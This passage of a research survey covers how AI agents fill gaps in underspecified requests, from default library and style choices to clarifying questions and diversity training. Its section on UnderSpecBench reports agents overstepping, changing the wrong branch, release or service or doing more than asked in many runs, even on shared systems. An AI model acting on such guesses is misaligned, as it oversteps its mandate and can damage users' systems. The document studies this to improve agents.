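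Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. No request named a product. Among responses with an identifiable main choice, the agent chose GitHub Actions in 94 per cent of those about automated testing and release, Stripe in 91 per cent of those about payments, and shadcn/ui in 90 per cent of those about buttons, menus and similar components. It recommended Vercel every time for hosting the two JavaScript web apps.

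The most popular tool was not always the default. Redux, a popular library for managing an app's data, came up 23 times but was never the main choice. When asked for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), the agent usually wrote its own system instead of using an existing service. Defaults also varied with the project. For example, the agent usually chose Railway to host Python apps. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a tool dominates because it is better or because it appears more often in training data. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents' contributions to code projects also followed the norms of each programming language, though existing projects may already have determined many of these choices.

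Earlier models sometimes made conventional choices that suited the task badly. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier by asking them to start projects that needed high performance, such as a fast trading platform. The models used Python in 58 per cent of cases, although it is slow for such work, and never used Rust, a common choice for fast programs. Their recommendations did not reliably predict what they used when they wrote the code. The percentages are out of date, but the mismatch shows why asking a model for advice may not reveal its defaults.

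Agents also have default visual styles. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warns developers that the model may settle into one style when a design brief is open-ended, which can look wrong for a dashboard or a healthcare app. If the user forbids a colour or asks for something "clean and minimal", the model tends to switch to another fixed palette. The model follows a concrete specification precisely, but the potter can't write one for a feeling she can't describe. Anthropic attributed its earlier models' purple gradients to the safe design choices that dominate web pages in the training data.

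OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for GPT-5.5, tell the model to limit purple gradients and cream and beige palettes, and not to make a landing page unless the task absolutely requires one. They also tell it to build the controls and views "that a target user would naturally expect". This comes close to telling the model to fill gaps with whatever is typical among users, and a model following it could easily add a shopping cart to a pottery website.

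Claude Sonnet 5 can have a default style even though Anthropic's guide says it "does not infer requests you didn't make", because an agent can leave out a feature nobody requested but must give a page some background colour. Reading the potter's words literally might therefore keep out the cart without making the page look any more like hers.

### How early choices persist

Once a project contains some code, an agent tends to copy it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents and a small web service for managing tasks. The agents had to add a feature, and six details of the code could each be written in two ways that passed the same tests. One was whether to return a task's identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1").

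When the project contained no relevant examples, all four agents shared the same default for each detail and chose it in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the opposite form, they followed that code in 359 of 360 runs, though the instructions for those runs asked them to follow existing conventions. Agents also mostly followed nearby code in four open-source projects where the task gave no guidance about the choice. They did so in all 945 working solutions that tested one detail and in 85 per cent of the 417 that tested another.

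The location of the examples mattered more than their number. The agent adopted the form of three example files 96 per cent of the time when they came from the part of the project it was extending, but only 4 per cent of the time when they came from a similar part of the same project. An unusual choice that the potter has established on her events page may therefore not carry over to her gallery.

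Copying helps users whose unusual choices are already in the code, because they don't have to repeat them. But code rarely records who made a choice or why. If an agent built the potter's first page with its own defaults, a later agent could treat those defaults as her decisions. Zhu and colleagues wrote the existing code themselves, so they didn't test agents on code that agents had written, but an agent reading the files would have little way to tell who wrote them.

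A written rule can override existing code. When the task stated which form to use and that this took priority over the existing code, agents complied and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs. They did so in 38 of 60 when the task gave only an example of the preferred form, and in none when it gave neither a rule nor an example. Someone who has noticed a default and can say what should replace it can therefore correct it easily.

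### Acting on the wrong target

An agent working on an existing system can also change the wrong thing. Ji and colleagues built the UnderSpecBench test from 69 families of routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), rolling back releases and silencing alerts. They based each family on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

Within each family, the environment and the correct action stayed the same while the instruction varied in three ways. It had four levels of clarity about what the user wanted done and four levels of precision about the target, which it could identify exactly or with a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects. The requested action also affected either a contained system or a shared one where mistakes would spread, a variable the researchers call the *blast radius*. This gives 4 × 4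 × 2 = 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 prompts in all.

The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in five combinations with three agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The agents worked in isolated containers and didn't need permission for individual commands. Afterwards, a program checked whether each agent had carried out the intended action and whether it had *overstepped*, meaning that it had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

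Agents overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs. The paper's abstract leaves out the restriction to runs in which the agent acted, but the body states it and the detailed results support it. Claude Code with Haiku, for example, acted safely in 21.4 per cent of all runs and overstepped in 27.0 per cent, so it acted in 48.4 per cent, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8 per cent. Neither range estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because most of the prompts were deliberately vague.

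The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. Each cell compares the clearest instructions with the vaguest, or a contained system with a shared one. A single run can count in both of the last two columns.

| What varied | Safe success (%) | Wrong target (%) | Did too much (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity of the target** | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| **Clarity of the intent** | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
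| **Blast radius** | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

An unclear target does the most harm because the agent has to act on something. If a user asks it to delete "the old branch" and several branches fit, the agent picks a plausible one from what it can see. Vague wording about the action is easier to recover from when the user could mean only one object. The potential for more damage doesn't make the agent's guess less accurate, since it doesn't indicate which object the user meant.

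However, the blast radius should affect whether the agent guesses at all. In the earlier example of the unwanted shop, the best decision reversed when a wrong guess would do enough harm. These agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones. They responded more to vagueness, acting in just over 70 per cent of runs with the clearest wording and just under 60 per cent with the vaguest. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the blast radius had only two levels, and a perfectly clear instruction may be safe to follow on any system. Still, none of the five combinations became much more cautious when a mistake would have done more damage.

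How often agents did too much depended heavily on what they were changing. On seven of the nine types of system, where a task usually changed one self-contained object, agents did too much in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs. On the two types that involved running services, such as traffic routing and server capacity, the rates were 59.8 and 77.2 per cent. A change to shared routing rules can affect services that the user never mentioned.

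The study appeared in July 2026 and did not test the strongest models available at the time. The models it tested differed in how readily they stopped to ask which object the user meant. Stronger models may do better when the system contains clues to the right object.

### When the project holds the answer

Sometimes the agent could find the missing information by looking in the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which payments on a website keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

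The retry module is a *stated requirement*, based on the owner's partial understanding of the problem. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work must satisfy, including that each order is charged exactly once. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, based on the request and what it finds in the project. The agent can improve this estimate by reading records and running tests, or it can deliver faulty work and wait for the owner to complain. Liu and colleagues use *outcome alignment* for the ability to meet the true requirements while the request is still incomplete, which is a different ideal from intent alignment.

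They measure it with TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements, which the agent can discover from the project, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all five. Another model plays the user, who doesn't know some of the requirements and may be wrong about the cause of the problem. The user's partial instruction covers none of the requirements in 39 per cent of tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in 11 per cent. For comparison, the agent also attempts each task with a full instruction.

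The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each of eight frontier models met every requirement. In the first column, the models were also told to follow the partial instruction literally.

| | Literal, first attempt | Partial, first attempt | Partial, within four attempts | Full, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| **GPT-5.6-Terra** | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
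| **GPT-5.6-Luna** | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| **Kimi-K3** | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| **MiMo-v2.6-Pro** | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| **MiMo-v2.6-Flash** | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

Agents' first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. This measure makes the loss look large, because an agent that meets four of the five requirements still fails. The average share of requirements met fell less, by 23.4 to 42.5 points. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, met 88.8 per cent of requirements with the full instruction and 48.8 per cent with the partial one.

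Agents met more of the requirements on the first attempt when their prompt described the user's messages as evidence and told them to investigate the project. The share they met was 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points higher than for agents told to be literal. This gap probably overstates how much a better prompt would help an ordinary agent, because the literal prompt told agents not to infer further requirements from documentation or failed experiments, and few developers would give that order.

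Planning first didn't help any of the three models tested complete more tasks. They had to investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything, but they often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. The share of requirements met rose by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Luna but fell by more than 11 points for Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also completed fewer tasks.

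Agents recovered more with feedback. After each failed attempt, the simulated user described a problem the work had caused, such as a double charge. Within four attempts, success rates rose to between 23.4 and 62.5 per cent, still 15.6 to 46.8 percentage points below what the same models achieved in one attempt with the full instruction. Agents fixed 45 per cent of the reported problems by the next attempt and another 15 per cent by the one after, leaving 40 per cent unfixed.

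A complaint describes a symptom, and the agent has to infer the full requirement from it. In one task, the user reports that a network connection stayed open after a response had finished. The connection should also close when a response fails or when the program stops reading it partway through, but agents sometimes fixed only the reported case.

Requirements were also harder to find when breaking them caused no visible error. In the software tasks, running the program often revealed a problem. The research tasks had requirements about matters such as control conditions and measurement ranges, which agents could learn only by reading the records carefully. With partial instructions, the frontier models achieved 56 to 81 per cent of their full-instruction scores on software tasks and 30 to 66 per cent on research tasks.

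Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by these eight models and four smaller ones, and concluded that 72 failed mainly because the agent mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent invented its own rule instead of using one the project documented. In 21, it ran a test that showed the error but never fixed the cause. In another ten, it followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. The invented rules may have been conventional defaults, but the researchers didn't check, so the results don't show that agents replace the evidence they miss with whatever is typical.

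### What only the user can supply

Liu and colleagues studied 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of people's conversations with coding agents, to see how often real requests leave out information that a project could supply. Users sent an average of 17 messages per session. In 56 per cent of the sessions, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

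The paper's abstract says these requirements could have been inferred "from the project". According to the appendix, annotators considered everything available before the user stated the requirement, including results and errors from the agent's own work. Some of this evidence didn't exist when the session began, so a careful agent could probably have inferred less than 52 per cent at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to request, which can make a requirement seem more obvious than it was. They judged that the other 48 per cent had to come from the user.

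TiGanEval excludes such requirements by design. The prompt for its task generator says that each requirement must be necessary for "any reasonable owner of the project". Almost every shop owner wants to avoid charging customers twice, so this is a common goal that the owner didn't think to state. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can find unstated common goals, but not whether they can recognise unusual ones.

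An unusual goal can still leave traces in a project. The potter's folder might contain a note that she doesn't ship, or an old website with opening hours and no cart. If she is starting from nothing, the folder may hold only photographs and a price list printed for visitors. Even a careful agent could take the price list as evidence that she wants an online shop. Reading more files helps only if some of them contain evidence that sets her apart from people who want one, and her idea of a welcoming page may not be in any file.

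The two benchmarks therefore reward different behaviour. In the payment example, the agent should keep investigating until it finds that the charges went through. If a user says "the old branch" and several branches fit, the agent should stop before deleting anything. An agent that has learned to trust its own inferences could improve at the first task and become more dangerous at the second.

Developers can influence how readily an agent acts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers two sample instructions for unclear requests. One tells the agent to "infer the most useful likely action and proceed", using its tools to find missing details. The other tells it to do research and make recommendations, but not to change any files until the user clearly asks. The first would probably give the potter a finished site with a cart, while the second would let her object before the agent builds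 one.

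## Can a model draw out an unstated goal by asking questions?

By asking the potter whether she sells online, an assistant could learn that her website doesn't need a shop before it builds one. It has to notice that her message doesn't say whether she does, choose that question from the hundreds it could ask about a website, and build a page that fits her answer. A model can be good at one of these three skills and poor at the others, and most experiments test only one or two of them.

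### Noticing that something is missing

Chatbots in 2024 seldom asked clarifying questions. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model classified more than 23 per cent of 600 requests from a public collection of conversations as lacking important information. One user, for example, wrote that a friend barely talked to them any more and they didn't know why. GPT-4 tended to answer incomplete requests directly or to hedge by covering many possibilities. The researchers suspect that preference tuning encourages this. Judges usually rate one reply at a time, and a question can look unhelpful because its benefit comes later in the conversation.

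Some newer models still don't ask about unstated goals. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent and expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. Their experiments used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. Four open-weight models were given some of a user's goals and the plan the user expected, and had to work out the remaining goals. None asked a question. However, the prompts requested an answer directly, and the models were fairly small (24 to 70 billion parameters), so this doesn't show that leading assistants would also fail to ask.

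Sikes and Sreedharan instructed models to ask questions of another model, which played the user and sometimes gave misleading answers. The results were mixed. The share of block puzzles in which Gemma-4-26B named exactly the right goals rose from 13 to 42 per cent, but Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 52 to 37 per cent on puzzles about planetary rovers. Qwen also added goals the user didn't have in 36 per cent of its answers, up from 11 per cent.

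Noticing a gap immediately may also be a different skill from filling it over a conversation. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on programming problems with details deleted or blurred. The best agent, GPT-5-Coder, identified 66 per cent of the missing technical details in its first reply and recovered 95 per cent by the end of a scripted conversation. Across the agents, performance on the first reply correlated only weakly with performance over the conversation (0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But with only eleven agents, the true relationship could be much stronger or absent.

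### Choosing the question that matters

The next experiment tells the models to interview the user, so they don't have to notice for themselves that something is missing. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote a full specification for each of 101 website projects, along with a short opening request that left details out, such as a request for a site to search for stocks and generate reports. The missing details made up 632 *implicit requirements*, divided fairly evenly between interaction (what users can do on the site), content (what it shows) and visual style. Another model played the user. It had access to these requirements but was told to reveal only what the interviewer asked about.

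Seven models could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and decide when to stop. DeepSeek V3.2 drew out 32 per cent of the implicit requirements, and the others drew out between 8 and 19 per cent. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 questions to find 13 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and found 8 per cent. Reasoning before each question helped models ask useful questions earlier, but it didn't reliably increase the number of requirements they found, and DeepSeek's share fell to 19 per cent when it reasoned first.

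Five of the seven models drew out less than 1 per cent of the simulated user's style preferences, and the other two drew out about 1 per cent. The simulated user had these preferences in writing and could easily have stated them, so the models must hardly ever have asked the right questions about style.

Results also varied with the type of site. On average, the models drew out 27 per cent of the implicit requirements for dashboards but only 5 per cent for online shops. Jin and colleagues suggest that gaps are easier to spot in dashboards because their structure is clearer. Another possibility is that models have such a complete picture of a typical shop that they find little to ask about, as may happen with human analysts who know a field well.

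### Working from a checklist

The same group built OntoAgent, a program that interviews users by working through a checklist, and described it in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers supply the checklist's three headings: interaction, content and style. A model then reads descriptions of other websites and adds topics under each heading, such as search, and details under each topic, such as how to sort the results. During an interview, OntoAgent picks the most relevant detail it hasn't covered and asks about it. If the user rejects a topic, OntoAgent skips the rest of it.

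The table shows the percentage of implicit requirements that each method drew out in ReqElicitGym. The middle row is the best earlier method, which prompts the model to avoid common interviewing mistakes but lets it choose its own questions.

| | Interaction | Content | Style | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model with simple instructions** | 19 | 13 | under 1 | 13 |
| **Best free-form method** | 70 | 65 | 17 | 52 |
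| **OntoAgent** | 74 | 64 | 55 | 69 |

The checklist alone raised the total from 13 to 41 per cent. Choosing the order of questions more carefully and skipping rejected topics accounted for the rest of the gain. OntoAgent drew out 55 to 68 per cent with six other models.

Nearly all of OntoAgent's advantage over the best free-form method came from style, where the comparison is uneven. The researchers gave OntoAgent three headings that match the categories the benchmark uses to sort its requirements, so a simple reminder to ask about style might have produced part of the gain. The checklist also came from the same collection of website descriptions as the test projects, though from a separate part of it.

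A checklist of common features can still help someone with an unusual goal, because it asks about features the model would otherwise assume. If most studios want a shop, the checklist will probably include online payment, and a potter who doesn't want one can say no. It won't help with a wish that hardly anyone else has, because a list drawn from other people's descriptions wouldn't include it.

### Inferring needs from what people say

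A model can also look for unstated needs in a finished conversation. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) introduced LENS, which gives a model an interview transcript and a list of the organisation's software. They tested it on twelve interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. In one, staff said that assessing analysts' performance included spending about two hours per analyst each month listening to recorded calls. LENS proposed software to transcribe the calls and check their quality.

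It inferred 104 such requirements. Two company experts, who were not among the paper's authors, judged on average that 75 per cent would save time. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged whether the software would be useful, not whether the people interviewed wanted it, so Sivakumar and colleagues treat the results as starting points for further discussion.

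LENS also extracted people's explicit requests, and its mistakes there show why such discussion is needed. Two-thirds of the requests it wrongly reported came from passages where someone had only mentioned doing a task by hand. People often want to automate manual work, but a potter who writes a note to each customer by hand may do so because she enjoys it.

### Using the answer

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a client's answers into working software. Its 100 tasks were based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. The researchers then made two copies of the conversation. In one, the agent built the software without further help and succeeded only if the software passed every test. In the other, the agent answered questions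 about what the client wanted, and those answers determined its clarification score.

On SWE-Clar, nine frontier models had clarification scores of 71.8 to 87.5 per cent and completed 39 to 67 per cent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra came first on both measures. These scores are much higher than those in ReqElicitGym, but the tests differ considerably. SWE-Clar gives half marks for partial answers and lets agents work out some requirements from the project's files. It excludes design-oriented tasks because they are difficult to grade objectively, so it provides little evidence about style.

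The agents failed more often by not asking about a requirement than by misunderstanding the client's answer. By the end of a typical interview, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6 to 53.7 per cent of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement, agents described it wrongly in 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of cases and incompletely in another 2.4 to 14.9 per cent.

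Agents could also understand a requirement and still fail to meet it. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that its program should report an error if it received malformed data. But its code converted the data into a list before checking it, so an invalid empty record looked like a valid empty list. Agents gave a correct explanation but failed the tests for 6.1 to 7.8 per cent of all requirements.

For two of the models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could learn from the client and when. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

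| | No questions | Questions while coding | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 6 | 26 | 49 | 75 |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | 5 | 13 | 39 | 71 |

Agents that asked questions before starting work recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing information. Asking during the work helped much less, even with no limit on the number of questions. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, which would fit the trouble models have when a request is spread over several messages. The potter should therefore get a better result if the agent asks about the shop before starting to build it.

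### Training a model to ask

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply for how the conversation turns out instead of how good the reply looks immediately. In one example, a user wants a function that uses NLTK, a Python library for processing language, to split a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user requested. The model could instead ask which splitting method the user prefers and how the function should handle errors.

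Training compares such replies in four steps:

1. A simulated user receives a hidden goal, in this case a particular finished program, and makes an incomplete request.
2. The model produces several possible replies.
3. The simulated user and the model continue the conversation from each reply, usually for a couple of turns.
4. The training program scores each continuation, averages the scores for each reply, and makes the higher-scoring replies more probable.

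The score for a continuation is

task success − length penalty + interactivity

where another model judges how interactive the conversation was. In the example, a judge that looks only at the immediate reply prefers the code, because it seems more complete. A test of immediate success gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question doesn't provide any. Looking two or three turns ahead clearly favours the question, because the user's answer allows the model to write the right program. The method thus estimates the value of a question by simulating what happens after it.

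Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model performed 18.5 per cent better on average, but this is a relative gain from a low base. For example, it solved 13 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 11 per cent for the prompted model, and 16.5 per cent of mathematics problems, compared with 12.5 per cent. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with the help of one of the models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those who used the original and spent 10.4 per cent less time.

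The trained model also asked more often when it didn't need to. On a set of questions about short passages, it asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it failed to answer directly in 28 per cent of clear cases, up from 10 per cent.

Two earlier projects introduced much of this approach. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had a model question simulated people with different personalities and tastes about everyday requests, such as one for a pasta recipe. A second model, which could see the person's description, wrote an ideal answer. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each combination of person and request, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the model on it. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72 per cent of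 tasks. Training only on the questions made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on final answers.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used prompting instead of training in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Their method, GATE, had GPT-4 learn about a person's preferences by asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or inventing examples for the person to judge. To learn what someone likes to read, GPT-4 might describe an article on fusion cooking and ask whether it appeals to them. To learn which email addresses a website should accept, it could invent an unusual one and ask whether the address should count as valid.

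The study involved 388 people and also covered when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. After asking someone questions for five minutes, GPT-4 could often predict their judgments better than it could from a description they had written. Participants reported that answering questions took less effort than writing a description and raised points they had not anticipated.

### What asking can miss

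If a model asks the potter how her website should feel, she may only say "welcoming", as most studio owners would. With GATE's invented examples, she could reject a page without explaining why. But if the pages all follow the usual style, her choice will reveal little about what she would have liked outside that style.

There is also little evidence that models can draw out such preferences from real people. OntoAgent's 55 per cent for style came from simulated users whose preferences were already in words. Jin and colleagues also had six people with software backgrounds play clients, who rated OntoAgent's interviews 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 5.11 for the best alternative. But the participants worked from prepared roles, so the study couldn't show whether OntoAgent helped anyone express something they hadn't been able to say before.

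Questions also take time, and the best number for the average user can be too low for someone with unusual tastes. In the study by Wu and colleagues, one person complained that the model prompted to ask questions kept repeating them. The trained model saved people time overall, so a few well-chosen questions can take less time than correcting a poor draft. One participant also valued it for "making you think of things you never thought of". This suggests that questions can help people work out what they want as well as state it, though a single comment is weak evidence.

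Simulated users make all of these methods look more reliable than they may be in practice. In ReqElicitGym, the user has a fixed list of wishes and says that it doesn't care about anything else. It never discovers a different main goal halfway through an interview, as the physician did in the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues. Unlike a real client, SWE-Clar's client has the complete requirements and a supervising model that checks its replies. The supervisor caught about 300 wrong drafts across 4,418 questions, and the client corrected most of them before the agent saw them.

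Researchers have tried to check whether the simulations are realistic. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with human participants and found that their simulated user revealed information at much the same points, with an agreement of 0.73 on the scale used for LENS. This is evidence that the simulation captures when people disclose a requirement, but not that it captures whether they know what they want. In the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, on average, 31 per cent of the requirements missing from the initial request emerged after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may have been slow to mention what they already knew, while others may have discovered new needs as the work progressed.

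The hardest limit is that a model can't deliberately ask about a possibility it hasn't considered. Tools that look for disagreement between a model's attempts therefore fail when every attempt makes the same assumption. Training on simulated conversations doesn't remove the problem, because it can reward only questions that the model happens to try and that matter to one of the simulated users. If none of those users wants a studio website without a shop, training won't reward the model for asking whether to include one.

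Checklists and open questions can reach some of these possibilities. For example, before OntoAgent abandons one of its three headings, it asks whether the user has any other requirements under it. Even a question based on a wrong assumption can help. If a model assumes the potter wants an online shop and asks which payment methods she wants to accept, she can reply that she doesn't sell online. But if it asks which of two common typefaces she prefers, she may pick one, and her preference for her own handwriting may never come up.

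## Does offering varied answers or changing the training help?

The potter may be unable to say how her website should feel but still recognise the right page when she sees it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of someone who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the draft not quite right. The assistant asks what tone they want, but they don't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. They realise only after several more turns that they want the essay to be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

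If the assistant had shown the emotional and distant drafts side by side, the user might have realised this sooner. But showing several drafts helps only if they differ in a way that matters to the user, and mode collapse makes a model write much the same draft every time.

### Several answers in one request

With *verbalized sampling*, a user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities in one request, which gets more varied answers without retraining. Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, provide a ready-made prompt for this. With it, the user requests five responses, each with a numerical probability, and tells the model to sample them at random. The user can request responses from the full range or only those with a probability below 0.10. In the paper's illustration, five separate requests for a coffee joke all produce the same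 pun about getting mugged, while one request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different jokes.

They argue that this works because the most typical reply depends on the request. The most typical reply to a request for a joke is one particular joke, but a typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes has to contain several. They expect such a reply to resemble the distribution the base model learned. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, which, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large sample of pretraining text.

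The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer if asked for only one. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared asking once for a distribution of travel destinations with asking repeatedly for a single destination. The single request produced 34 or 35 destinations, while the repeated requests produced very little variety.

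The next table shows how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged across models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poems** | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| **Stories** | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| **Jokes** | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests did. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 59 per cent of this gain for stories and 89 per cent for jokes. Human raters noticed a clearer benefit from adding probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling.

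Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems by a 70-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family. After preference tuning, poems from single requests had 23.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, while those from verbalized sampling had 66.8 per cent. Much of the variety therefore remained in the model after tuning but was hard to get with single requests. However, the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the writing, especially in smaller models.

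### Variety that misses the user's goal

More variety doesn't direct the answers towards what a particular user wants. Suppose each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing the page the potter has in mind. The chance that five attempts include it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 per cent. With fifty attempts the chance is about 39 per cent, and she would need 69 for an even chance. Five answers in one reply aren't independent, because the model can avoid repeating itself, but they are still unlikely to include the page she wants.

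Restoring the base model's variety improves her chances more if that model would have produced her page fairly often, but it helps little if the page was already rare there. In the earlier example of three equally good websites, typicality bias cut the third site's share from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent. At that share, five attempts would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. Restoring the 10 per cent share would raise that chance to 41 per cent.

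The answers can also vary in the wrong respect. Five pages with different colours and typefaces might all have a shopping cart. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) warns that many attempts can return to the same idea and only appear to explore. It also finds that telling the model to diverge works well and takes little compute. The potter could ask for five sites that bring in customers in different ways, but only if she has realised that she has this choice.

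### Training on a spread of answers

Instruction tuning can make a model worse at adapting to examples, and Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to avoid this. It starts from a base model and works as follows:

1. Choose a task with many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers or a set of poems in the same form.
2. Write a description of the task, followed by the examples in random order. Leave out the description about one time in five.
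3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it, and correct it only for errors on the outputs, not on the description or the survey questions.
4. Go through the data no more than once, which helps to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

When a model has only a description, many outputs are possible, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often each output really occurs. Once it has several of a person's answers, it does best by shifting its probabilities towards what that person would say. Ordinary fine-tuning on one answer per request gives a model little practice at this.

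To measure variety, the researchers wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. They generated 100 answers to each and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows the average for Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

| | Description only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| **Instruction-tuned models** | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| **Spectrum-tuned models** | 36.7 | 49.2 |

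Most of the base models' answers were invalid without examples, while the instruction-tuned models mostly repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning helped most when the prompt contained only a description, as short requests usually do.

The gains were smaller when models had to predict individuals' choices in tasks from sources they hadn't trained on. On the World Values Survey, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 26 per cent, compared with the base model's 22, but its accuracy was only half a percentage point higher. In 15 accuracy comparisons with the base models, Spectrum Tuning was better in three, worse in two and about the same in ten. It therefore mostly preserves the base model's ability to adapt.

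The resulting models are not yet good general assistants. They performed worse than instruction-tuned models on standard ability tests, and in a trial with chat requests they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". This is a serious drawback for users who do state an unusual wish. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need to combine the two kinds of model or choose between them for each use.

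### Rewarding good answers that differ

Developers can also add variety to the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called Darling. For each request, the model writes eight answers and a reward model scores their quality. A classifier then groups answers that mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that fall outside its group, and its reward is

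quality × diversity

Because the scores are multiplied, a strange but poor answer still gets a low reward. Suppose seven of the eight websites have a shop, one doesn't, and all are equally good. If the classifier groups the seven together, each gets a diversity score of 1/7, while the one without a shop gets 1. Unlike ordinary preference tuning, this favours a rare answer over equally good common ones. But it can reward only answers that the model produces. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of producing a certain kind of website on each attempt, about 92 per cent of groups of eight won't include one.

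The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat requests. The table's first results column shows the average number of meaningfully different answers on a test of variety, and the second shows how often a model judge preferred the answers to those of a reference model.

| | Different answers | Preferred by judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
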